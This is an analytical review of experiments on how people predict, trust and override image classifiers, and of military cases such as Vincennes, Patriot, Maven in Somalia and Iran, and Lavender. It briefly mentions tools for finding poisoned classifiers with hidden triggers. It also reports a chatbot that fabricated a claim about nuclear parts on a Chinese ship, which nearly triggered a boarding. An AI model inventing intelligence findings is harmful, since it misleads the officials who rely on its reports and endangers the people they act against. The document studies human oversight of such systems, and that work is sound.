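The programme's clearest successes were tools for people with time to investigate. One helped engineers find "poisoned" classifiers, which someone has trained to give a wrong label whenever a hidden trigger, such as a coloured patch, is in the image. As of September 2020, people using the tool to generate and test possible triggers did better than automated systems. Other researchers used explanation methods to make a classifier compare its evidence with the evidence it had used in training. Its accuracy at telling similar aircraft apart rose from 87.5% to 88.9%, without an operator having to interpret anything.

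In one study, radiologists were shown example images as explanations, chosen to teach them how software would label a scan for a collapsed lung. They could predict the software's answer better than they could identify the condition, which shows that an explanation can improve an expert's mental model of the software. To catch an error, however, they would also need to judge the condition correctly.

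Gunning and colleagues concluded that different users need different explanations, so there is no universal solution, and that measuring whether an explanation works still needs much more research. They had assumed that more explainable models would be less accurate, but came to think that training a system to explain itself can sometimes improve it. An attempt to build a computational model of how explanation works in people's minds proved too ambitious.

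Turek's 2021 slides also describe using explanations in reviews after a mission. An analyst with an hour to examine a wrong label could compare heat maps for several classes, paint out the suspected cue and send the results to the developers. The next operator might then get a better classifier, or at least a warning about when to doubt the current one.

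## Experiments on how people predict and accept machine labels

A warning about when to doubt a classifier helps only if operators can recognise the doubtful cases. To do so, they need a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves that they can use to predict it. A bridge officer with a good mental model of the ship's detector might expect it to mistake a fishing boat running for harbour for a fast attack craft, and would check that label through binoculars. Researchers have tested how well people form such models, mostly in experiments with members of the public.

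### Predicting a classifier's answers

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory asked 149 online participants to predict whether a classifier would label a picture as baseball (*Won't you see my neighbor?*, 2022). Most of the non-baseball pictures showed other sports. A convolutional network turned each picture into 4,096 numbers, and a second program chose the label from those numbers by combining the votes of many simple decision rules.

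Each participant saw three blocks of 20 pictures. For each picture, they said whether they thought it was about baseball, predicted the classifier's answer, rated their confidence and then learned the actual answer the classifier had given. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw the picture's four "nearest neighbours", the pictures that the network represented most similarly. To find these, the researchers reduced the 4,096 numbers to two, which placed every picture on a flat map, and took the four closest pictures.

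The classifier was normally more than 90% accurate, but the researchers chose pictures so that it was right on 14 of the 20 in each block, with three false positives and three false negatives. The table gives the average number of correct predictions.

| Group | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the picture only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Also saw neighbours from the second block | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

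The neighbours clearly helped, but a participant who always predicted that the classifier would be right would have scored 14. To beat that score, people had to foresee more errors than they imagined:

$$\text{score} = 14 + (\text{errors foreseen}) - (\text{errors wrongly predicted})$$

In the last block, people without neighbours wrongly predicted an average of 1.2 more errors than they correctly predicted. People with neighbours correctly predicted an average of 0.3 more errors than they wrongly predicted. Neither group's mental model was much better than assuming that the classifier is usually right.

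This scoring heavily penalizes a cautious operator, because it counts a needless doubt the same as a missed error. Someone who foresaw three of the six errors and wrongly predicted four others would score only 13. In the field, that person would make four unnecessary checks but catch half of the wrong labels, which might be a very good trade-off before a strike.

The neighbours helped participants through a simple cue, which was how many of them belonged to the class the classifier chose. Participants tended to do better when most did and worse when few did. They could use this cue without understanding what the network responds to. Their written comments varied a lot. One successful participant had decided that the field and the uniforms were more important to the classifier than bats and gloves. A less successful one wrote that "the only thing that changed over the course of the experiment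 was my confusion".

Seeing the neighbours also made people worse at deciding for themselves whether a picture was about baseball. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% in the second and 93.4% in the third, while people who did not see neighbours stayed at about 98%. On one picture, only 56% of those who saw neighbours gave the correct class, compared with 99% of those who did not. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the pictures the way the machine classified them, though some may have confused the two questions.

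For an operator, the harm outweighs the benefit. The label is already on the screen, so the operator needs to predict it only when deciding which labels to check. Checking a label depends on the operator's own judgement of the image, and the similar images made that judgement worse. If a display offers similar images at all, it would be safer to show them after the operator has recorded a judgement.

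An earlier study by some of the same researchers (Bos and colleagues, 2019) had even less encouraging results. According to Glasgow and colleagues, people did not learn to predict an image classifier over several trials, and they tended to assume that it saw images as they did, which is natural for someone with no other model of vision. People and networks often fail on different images, so an operator who makes this assumption will often expect errors on the wrong ones.

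### Guessing which wrong label a machine chose

In other experiments, people appear much better at predicting a machine's labels. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used 48 abstract patterns that other researchers had generated to fool AlexNet, an early convolutional network. For example, AlexNet had labeled one round golden blob "bagel". Two hundred people saw each pattern with AlexNet's label and a random label from another pattern, and picked the one they thought the machine had chosen. They were right 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

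The random label was often easy to rule out, since a golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. A follow-up experiment therefore had people choose between AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". People still tended to pick the first choice for 71% of the patterns, down from 94% with random labels. In a harder version, people chose from all 48 labels. AlexNet's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% by chance.

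People could also often work out the machine's mistake when the image had an obvious correct answer. In one experiment, Zhou and Firestone showed people 100 handwritten digits that had been altered to make a network misread them, and asked which other digit the machine had labeled each one as. Of the participants, 89% chose the machine's answer more often than chance. With nine possible wrong digits, chance is about 11%, so a participant could be among that 89% while being right on only a fifth of the images.

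The results are consistent because the tasks were different. Zhou and Firestone's participants only had to identify the machine's label, and they either knew that the label was strange or had it among their options. Glasgow's participants had to predict whether the machine would make a mistake on a particular picture. An operator may know that if the classifier mislabels a lorry carrying pipes, the label will probably be "missile launcher", but still not know whether the "missile launcher" now on the screen is a lorry carrying pipes.

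Assuming that the machine sees as people do also works better for Zhou and Firestone's task. When they asked people what each pattern was, without mentioning a machine, the answers matched AlexNet's about as well as before. People had apparently been predicting the machine's labels from their own sense of what each pattern resembled, which was close enough to the network's labels for these patterns. The same habit could mislead them about when errors happen, because it gives them no reason to expect an error on an image they find easy.

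Operators could still use this ability. Before a mission, a crew could list the objects in the area that look most like each target, such as pipe lorries for launchers, and check the labels on those objects more carefully. The list would miss errors that depend on cues people can't see.

### Learning where a system fails

Participants in the baseball study had only 60 pictures to learn from and did not know which properties mattered. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) simplified the problem to find out which kinds of failure people can learn. They call the division between cases a system gets right and cases it gets wrong its "error boundary", which is different from the boundary between its classes. A classifier might use a complicated rule to separate tanks from lorries and still have a simple error boundary, such as "wrong whenever the vehicle is under netting".

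Their participants played a game in which objects of various shapes, colours and sizes passed along an assembly line. An AI system called Marvin said whether each object was defective. The player could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that computed the correct one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and the button earned nothing. If Marvin has a probability p of being right, accepting is worth, on average,

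$$4p - 16(1-p) = 20p - 16 \text{ cents}$$

which is positive only when p is above 0.8. The researchers set the defects at random, so players could not learn to spot them and could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

On average, players improved with practice. One player faced a Marvin that failed on small circles. After some costly mistakes, the player learned to override it on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones, and worked out only after about 45 rounds that the colour was irrelevant. An operator who sees a detector fail on a green lorry in woodland might similarly conclude that it has trouble with green lorries, when the trees caused the failure.

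Players learned simple error boundaries more easily. They earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of properties, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible properties, since there were more possible explanations for each failure. A military image has far more properties than the objects in the game.

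Players also had difficulty when Marvin's failures were partly random. They still improved when Marvin was always right outside the problem group and wrong on 85% or 70% of the objects inside it. But when it was wrong on 85% of the objects inside the group and 15% of those outside, the share of players who chose the better action stayed close to half. The payments may partly explain this. When Marvin was right 85% of the time outside the group, accepting earned an average of only 1 cent instead of 4, so players had little to gain by learning to trust it there.

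Bansal and colleagues point out that failures can look random to a person when they depend on something only the machine can detect. This is a serious problem for image classifiers, which may respond to faint patterns or background echoes that an operator can't see. Two tanks may look the same on the screen, but the network may label one correctly and the other wrongly for a consistent reason. The operator can then learn only how often labels of that kind are wrong.

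The experiments had only 25 paid workers in each condition, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. Removing them probably made the learning look better than it was. The difference between simple and complicated failures is still plausible. If two classifiers are about equally accurate, a unit may do better with the one whose errors its operators can describe in a sentence.

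### When a better version makes the team worse

Operators who have learned where a classifier fails can make more mistakes after an update that improves it. Suppose a crew looks at 100 vehicles, 80 in the open and 20 under netting. The old classifier labels every vehicle in the open correctly and every vehicle under netting wrongly. Knowing this, the crew accepts the labels in the open and correctly identifies the netted vehicles itself. The developers then install a version that labels every netted vehicle correctly but mislabels 10 in the open. The classifier now makes 10 errors instead of 20, but if the crew still accepts every label in the open, it will get 10 vehicles wrong instead of none.

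| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels in the open, of 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Correct labels under netting, of 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy of a crew that checks only the netted vehicles | 100% | 90% |

Although the classifier improves by 10 points, the crew does 10 points worse because it checks labels that no longer need checking and accepts others that do. The update therefore harms the operators who had paid most attention to the old version. A crew that had learned nothing about that version and accepted every label would have improved from 80% to 90%.

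Bansal and colleagues summarise their related experiments, in which updating to a more accurate system could reduce the performance of people working with it. They measure how "backward compatible" an update is by the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In their example, the new version gets 70 of those 80 cases right, or 87.5%. They suggest that engineers add a penalty in training for new errors on cases where users have learned to trust the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) also argues that updates should stay in line with the expectations users build up over many interactions.

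The penalty may stop the classifier from becoming as accurate as it could be. A unit that could retrain its operators with every update might prefer the more accurate version. But the 18th Airborne Corps' developers revised an algorithm every 90 days, which gives operators little time to learn a new pattern of failures before it changes again. Developers could include a short note with each version listing the kinds of object it now labels less well than before, so that operators would at least know that what they had learned was out of date.

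### Following advice about aircraft

Operators can know that a system makes mistakes and still accept a wrong label. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other available evidence. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to follow one's own judgement over an algorithm's advice, even when one knows the algorithm is more reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a short guide to an aircraft's features to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. They then received advice, except in some rounds, and could change their answer. The survey attributed the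 advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The researchers chose at random whether the advice would be right or wrong, so about half of it would have contradicted the participant's first answer. If people changed their answers only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements. This isn't necessarily bias, because participants got only 53% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than chance, and many of them could reasonably expect a trained adviser to do better.

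Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to be more balanced. They combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest score, rose to 25% as scores increased, and then fell to 16% for people with the highest score.

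The rise is better supported than the fall. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, and three-quarters had a background score below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the figure of 16% is based on very few people. The outcome also counts following correct advice the same as following wrong advice. A separate result is more relevant to accuracy. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. These results compare different people, so they don't show that teaching someone about AI would have the same effect.

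People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. The description of the adviser mattered less, as calling the algorithm extensively tested raised the rate of changes by only about 1.7 percentage points.

### Cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias on the five easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves.

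| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI, and background in AI. The 95% intervals are wide, at 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, but they don't overlap.

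The real difference between the public and the cadets may be larger than these figures suggest. Wrong advice can change a correct answer to a wrong one only if the person was already right. If people did as well on the easier aircraft as they did in practice, 100 pieces of wrong advice would contradict about 52 correct answers from the public and change 18 of them, or about one in three. For the cadets, they would contradict about 77 correct answers and change 8, or about one in nine. In the remaining cases, the wrong advice would agree with a mistake the person had already made. The study doesn't count this as automation bias, but an operator whose wrong first impression is confirmed may be just as dangerous.

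The last row is weak evidence about algorithm aversion, both in cadets and in the other group, though Kahn and colleagues interpret it as showing that cadets were as averse as everyone else. Only about half of the advice was correct, so rejecting correct advice in 45% of all rounds would mean rejecting it in about 90% of the rounds where it was given, which is unlikely. The count appears to include everyone who didn't change their answer, even those who had agreed with the advice from the start. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate distrust from other reasons for keeping an answer.

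The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public's rates barely differed, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets' habit is promising in future officers because a well-tested system should be right more often in the field. It couldn't improve their accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random regardless of the description.

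Military education may explain the cadets' advantage, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy, whereas the public came from nine countries. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many people. The cadets may also have tried harder. The public scored 52% in practice, choosing between two answers with a guide on the screen and no time limit, which suggests that many of them weren't looking closely. The cadets' greater knowledge of AI is not a convincing explanation, because the background score that was so important in the 2023 study did not predict automation bias in this one.

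### Accepting labels on images that are hard to see

The aircraft experiments used advice that researchers had made right or wrong at random, but Ingram, Moreton and colleagues used labels from an actual network, AlexNet, in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*. They showed 74 people, mainly students at the University of Glasgow, 160 pictures of animals, vehicles, food and other everyday things, each with a label that participants could keep or replace. Half of the labels were wrong. The researchers also cropped and blurred half of the pictures to make the labels hard to judge.

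| Picture and label | Kept the label | Average trust in the classifier, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear picture, correct label | 86.9% | 72 |
| Blurred picture, correct label | 60.2% | 51 |
| Blurred picture, wrong label | 31.3% | 36 |
| Clear picture, wrong label | 6.6% | 24 |

People kept wrong labels almost five times as often when the picture was blurred, and they also rejected more correct ones. With half of the labels correct to begin with, 93% of the labels people kept were correct for clear pictures, but only 66% were for blurred ones. A human check was therefore much less effective when people couldn't see the object clearly. Part of this difference may be due to the choice of pictures, because participants found the blurred pictures with wrong labels less familiar than those with correct labels.

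An operator's view of a small object on the horizon or a vehicle in radar clutter is more like a blurred picture than a clear one. Requiring a person to approve every label provides the least protection on such images. The operator needs a way to say "I can't tell", and the people who receive the report need to know that nobody has confirmed the label.

Ingram and colleagues also tested whether displaying the network's confidence would help. Participants worked with a plain display and with three others that showed the confidence as a colour, a percentage or a bar graph. Most preferred to see the confidence, but it didn't significantly raise their trust or make them noticeably better at keeping correct labels and rejecting wrong ones. The bar graph also added nearly three seconds to each picture. Half of the labels were wrong, so more trust would often have been a mistake, and the failure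 to raise it isn't a fault in itself. It is more disappointing that the displays didn't help people sort the labels. A score can help with sorting only if it is usually higher for correct labels than for wrong ones, so this result doesn't count against showing a well-calibrated score.

The participants also filled in a questionnaire about how readily they trust machines. Those who scored higher were slightly more likely to keep correct labels, but no more likely to keep wrong ones. Such a questionnaire would therefore do little to help a commander find the operators most prone to accepting errors. The commander would learn much more by giving operators wrong labels and counting how many they accept.

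### Whether a person and a classifier do better together

As with the fake hotel reviews, a person and a classifier together may do better than the person alone but worse than the classifier alone. Suppose an operator is right 70% of the time, a classifier 90% and the two together 85%. A report could describe this result as either "AI assistance raised accuracy by 15 points" or "human review lowered accuracy by 5 points".

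*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) is a systematic review and meta-analysis of when such combinations help. A meta-analysis puts the results of many experiments on a common scale and averages them, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. One such scale is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results vary. For example, if individual scores typically vary by 10 points, a combination that scores 15 points above the operator alone and 5 points below the classifier alone is 1.5 units better than the operator and 0.5 units worse than the classifier. Anyone who cites an average from such a study therefore has to say whether it compares the combination with the human or with the AI.

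A commander who can choose freely between an operator, a classifier and both together should compare the combination with the better of the other two. If law or policy requires a person to approve a strike whatever the classifier's accuracy, it is more useful to compare different ways of combining them. Even a precise average across many tasks wouldn't show which option is best for one unit, because the result depends on how accurate the operator and the classifier each are on that unit's images, and on whether the operator can tell which of the classifier's labels to change.

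Counting only the wrong labels that people accept can favour the wrong training or display. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 vehicles correctly. One operator corrects 60 wrong labels and changes 20 correct labels to wrong ones, which raises the number of correct labels to 940. A second, more suspicious operator corrects 80 wrong labels but changes 120 correct ones to wrong ones, which lowers the number to 860. The second operator looks better by the definition of automation bias, but makes the labels less accurate overall.

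### From online participants to trained crews

A trained crew could be better or worse than these participants at rejecting wrong labels. An experienced image analyst knows what a launcher looks like from above and which units are in the area, an advantage that people in the baseball and AlexNet experiments did not have. But the analyst may also have watched a system get thousands of labels right, which could encourage blind trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

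The error rates in the experiments were also artificially high. The classifier was wrong on 30% of the pictures in the baseball study and 50% in Ingram's, and half of the advice in the aircraft study was wrong, so participants had frequent reminders that the machine could fail. A crew whose classifier is wrong on 2 labels in 100 might go through a whole watch without noticing an error.

Participants in the baseball study and the assembly-line game learned the correct outcome after every decision. Crews often learn it much later, or never if nobody goes back to check whether the object was really a tank. They might then take a lack of complaints as evidence that the labels were right. This could make them confident in a wrong mental model of the classifier, and more experience wouldn't necessarily improve it.

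Kahn and colleagues note that participants in the aircraft task could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation gave no alert. A crew watching drone video would make this kind of error by missing a vehicle that the detector didn't mark. The task also did not include the pressure of a superior waiting for an answer, a long shift, or colleagues who each assume that someone else has checked.

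Kahn and colleagues propose similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military and officers later in their careers, any of whom may be more or less prone to automation bias than cadets. The most informative test for a particular unit would use its own crews, images and classifier, with known wrong labels placed among the real ones in an exercise. But realistic errors are rare. If 2% of 1,000 labels are wrong, a crew sees only 20 wrong labels. If it accepts 4 of them, its true rate of accepting wrong labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Making 20% of the labels wrong would give a much more precise estimate from the same 1,000 labels, but it would also make the crew more wary. A unit can avoid this by keeping the error rate realistic and combining the results of many exercises, as long as the classifier doesn't change in the meantime.

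## What is known from military operations

In an exercise, a unit can plant wrong labels and count how many its crew accepts. After a real strike, outsiders usually have only a few facts, and they need to separate what the machine displayed, what the operator knew, what the commander decided, and what caused the harm. Civilians may die even when the machine's detection was correct, and an operator may have had good reason to accept a detection that was wrong.

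### Aegis and Patriot

In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot and the cruiser's combat system, Aegis, tracked objects by radar and applied rules that engineers had written, and neither used a deep network. The table is based on the findings of the US Navy's inquiry into the airliner and the British inquiry into the Tornado.

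| Question | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine output | An aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code | An object classed as a missile that homes in on radars |
| What the crew believed | The aircraft was descending towards the ship and had sent a military code | A missile was coming at them, and it had not answered an electronic identification query |
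| Decision | The captain fired | The crew fired in self-defence |
| Cause | People misread or misreported correct data while the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats | The rules for recognising such missiles were too broad, the crew's training did not prepare them to question the result, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed |

The cruiser's crew would probably have spared the airliner if they had relied more on the machine's data, while the Patriot crew might have spared the Tornado if they had relied less on the machine's classification. Telling operators to trust machines more, or less, would have helped in one case and done harm in the other.

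*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) argues that policymakers who insist on human judgement assume that people have enough time and judge better than machines. The Vincennes case supports this argument. Some of Maven's developers go much further. One told Katrina Manson about a friendly-fire incident he had witnessed in 2011 and said that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot", according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven. The Patriot losses are a counterexample, though a modern classifier would fail for different reasons.

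### A vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home from work at an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes what happened next, drawing on Manson's book for Maven's role. Most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

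The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

On this account, the machine's output was correct, because there was a vehicle, but a correct detection doesn't show who is inside. Suppose that 1 in 5 vehicles on the roads around such a raid carries fighters, and that 99% of the detector's "vehicle" labels are right. If the detector is equally good at finding both kinds of vehicle, the chance that a detected vehicle carries fighters is 19.8%. A perfect detector would raise this only to 20%. Further evidence about who is inside has to come from elsewhere, such as the vehicle's route, its behaviour or a report from the ground.

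If people had missed a vehicle, they had not been following its journey either. An analyst who had watched it leave an olive press would have had reason to doubt that it was bringing reinforcements. When a detector draws attention to an object late, the operator may have a correct label but know almost nothing about where the object has been or what it has done.

The public accounts don't reveal what else the commander knew, or whether he would have acted differently if a person had spotted the vehicle, so they can't show that he trusted the machine blindly. If he made a mistake, it was probably in treating a vehicle near the raid as a threat, and teaching him how networks misclassify objects would not have prevented that.

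### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi's investigation also ran as The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), a headline that invites readers to assume a cause. It compares Airwars' records for the two years before and after December 2017, when, by Manson's account, Maven reached an airbase in Somalia. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the article on a little-known website, gives these figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

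| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher number of deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but chance could easily produce such a difference with numbers this small.

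Policy changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened rules that had required commanders to be nearly certain that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began using private contractors more. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths, even without the software. Maven could also have led to more strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster.

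The starting date is also doubtful. Kraus reports that the special operators in Somalia at first found Maven's software useless and disconnected it, and came to use it only over time, with a contractor's help. Some of the strikes in the second column may therefore have been as unrelated to Maven as those in the first.

Counts of deaths also vary by source. In February 2020, The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in Somalia from more than a decade of strikes and raids, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Airwars' figures are much more believable, but they are still minimum counts of reported deaths. They are good evidence that harm rose after December 2017 but very weak evidence about whether Maven raised it, and they give no support to the claim that Maven made strikes safer.

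### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. Hudson reports in Foreign Policy in Focus that Iranian authorities' counts of the dead, mainly pupils and teachers, range from 155 to over 175.

Many people blamed AI for the attack. *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack. But the OECD marks that summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's view, so it is not evidence of the cause.

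Maven was widely used in the war on Iran. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Hudson puts the number of strikes at 13,500 and says that Maven supported almost all of them. If so, knowing that Maven supported a strike is little help in judging whether it hit the right target. The platform also displays targets that people chose years earlier, so its use doesn't show that a classifier had labeled anything.

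*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relies on former military officials and unnamed people familiar with parts of the campaign. They described how a fixed site, such as the Revolutionary Guard compound in this case, normally becomes a target. Analysts add it to a list that US Central Command has built over decades, and military lawyers examine the list. Reviewers check the target again one or two days before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images.

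By this account, the reviewers had outdated information. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school, but the analysts either missed this or failed to add it to the targeting database. Military experts told Albergotti it was unclear whether anyone had asked for the computer-vision comparison. If nobody did, operators may have had no machine output about the building to trust or reject.

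This explanation is more plausible than a classifier error, because the compound had long been listed and could be found without a detector. But it comes mostly from people speaking anonymously or describing usual practice, and the headline is stronger than that evidence supports. Albergotti's further claim, that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, is speculative. A program that compares images might have flagged the new wall, but a person would still have had to find out that a school was behind it.

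The official inquiry could settle much of this, but the Pentagon has been slow to publish it:

- By the end of March, the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. The Arms Control Association cites a New York Times report that the inquiry had found the United States responsible.
- The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN, reports that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike but that the Pentagon had not released the results.
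- In September, PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cited officials involved in the inquiry who said that the US knew within hours that it was responsible. PressTV is Iran's state broadcaster, so its choice of quotations needs caution.
- In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the findings had been all but finished for months. Advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff that they would stay unpublished until after 3 November at the earliest.

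The evidence of American responsibility for the strike is therefore strong, but the explanation of its cause rests on unofficial accounts. If those accounts are right, the people who approved the strike trusted an old database entry without checking whether it was still accurate. This resembles blind trust in a classifier, but the remedy would be different. Knowing how a deep network works would not have helped them, whereas a rule that someone must compare recent images and public records before each strike might have. An analysis in Lawfare similarly argues that the problem was the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it.

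### A chatbot's report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account, which relies on four people familiar with the episode. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and generated the false claim that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn this claim into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

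Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board a ship when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the regional special operations command answered its questions.

A language model made this error about a document, and no image classifier was involved. The case is relevant to classifiers because the false claim became harder to recognise as it passed from one desk to the next. Readers saw a report in a familiar format that did not show that a chatbot had supplied the main finding. Readers can lose track of where an image label came from in the same way. The officials caught this error because they could still reach the original material and took the time to read it.

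### How operators behave in the field

Published reports describe users who ignored Maven and users who accepted its detections very quickly. The operators in Somalia who disconnected it may have been right, since more than half of its detections there were wrong. Bot Mutiny, summarising The Intercept's reading of Manson's book, reports that the first models' accuracy fell below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Even so, during one raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed.

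The best-known example of the opposite behaviour is an army targeter who, according to GZERO Media, found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". Kraus quotes an officer from Manson's book in almost the same words, so the two reports probably describe one person. Neither gives the share of those targets that were wrong, so the clicking alone doesn't prove blind trust.

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an Israeli intelligence source who used Lavender during Israel's war in Gaza. The tool marked people as possible targets because of apparent links to Hamas. The source spent about 20 seconds on each target and described having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". This is stronger evidence of blind trust than the targeter's clicking, because the source admits to adding nothing. But this is one anonymous person's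 account, and Lavender judged people's connections rather than labeling objects in an image.

Witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure manual control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The warning is reasonable, given how poorly people in experiments rejected wrong labels when they could not see the object well. But it is a judgement about risk, and nobody has published a count of how often military operators accept wrong labels in the field.

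### Records that would measure blind trust

The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student, shows how little outsiders can learn without better records. In February 2024, the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer said computer vision had helped identify threats. One strike hit a parked car and killed al-Rawi, who was standing a few metres away. The US military later accepted that it had killed a civilian.

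When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes its technology officer had described. Even if a classifier found the car, it may have labeled the car correctly, and the error may have been a failure to notice a bystander.

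Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not examine the technology behind the choice of target. Yet the Pentagon's own principles require its AI systems to be traceable. To measure blind trust, investigators would need to follow each label from the image to the decision:

| Record | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| The image, label, confidence score and software version | To establish what the machine displayed |
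| The other evidence on the screen and the time the operator spent | To judge whether the operator could have noticed an error |
| For a sample of cases, the operator's own judgement before seeing the label | To find out whether the label changed it |
| Whether the operator accepted, rejected or could not judge the label | To measure reliance |
| What the object later proved to be | To tell right labels from wrong ones |
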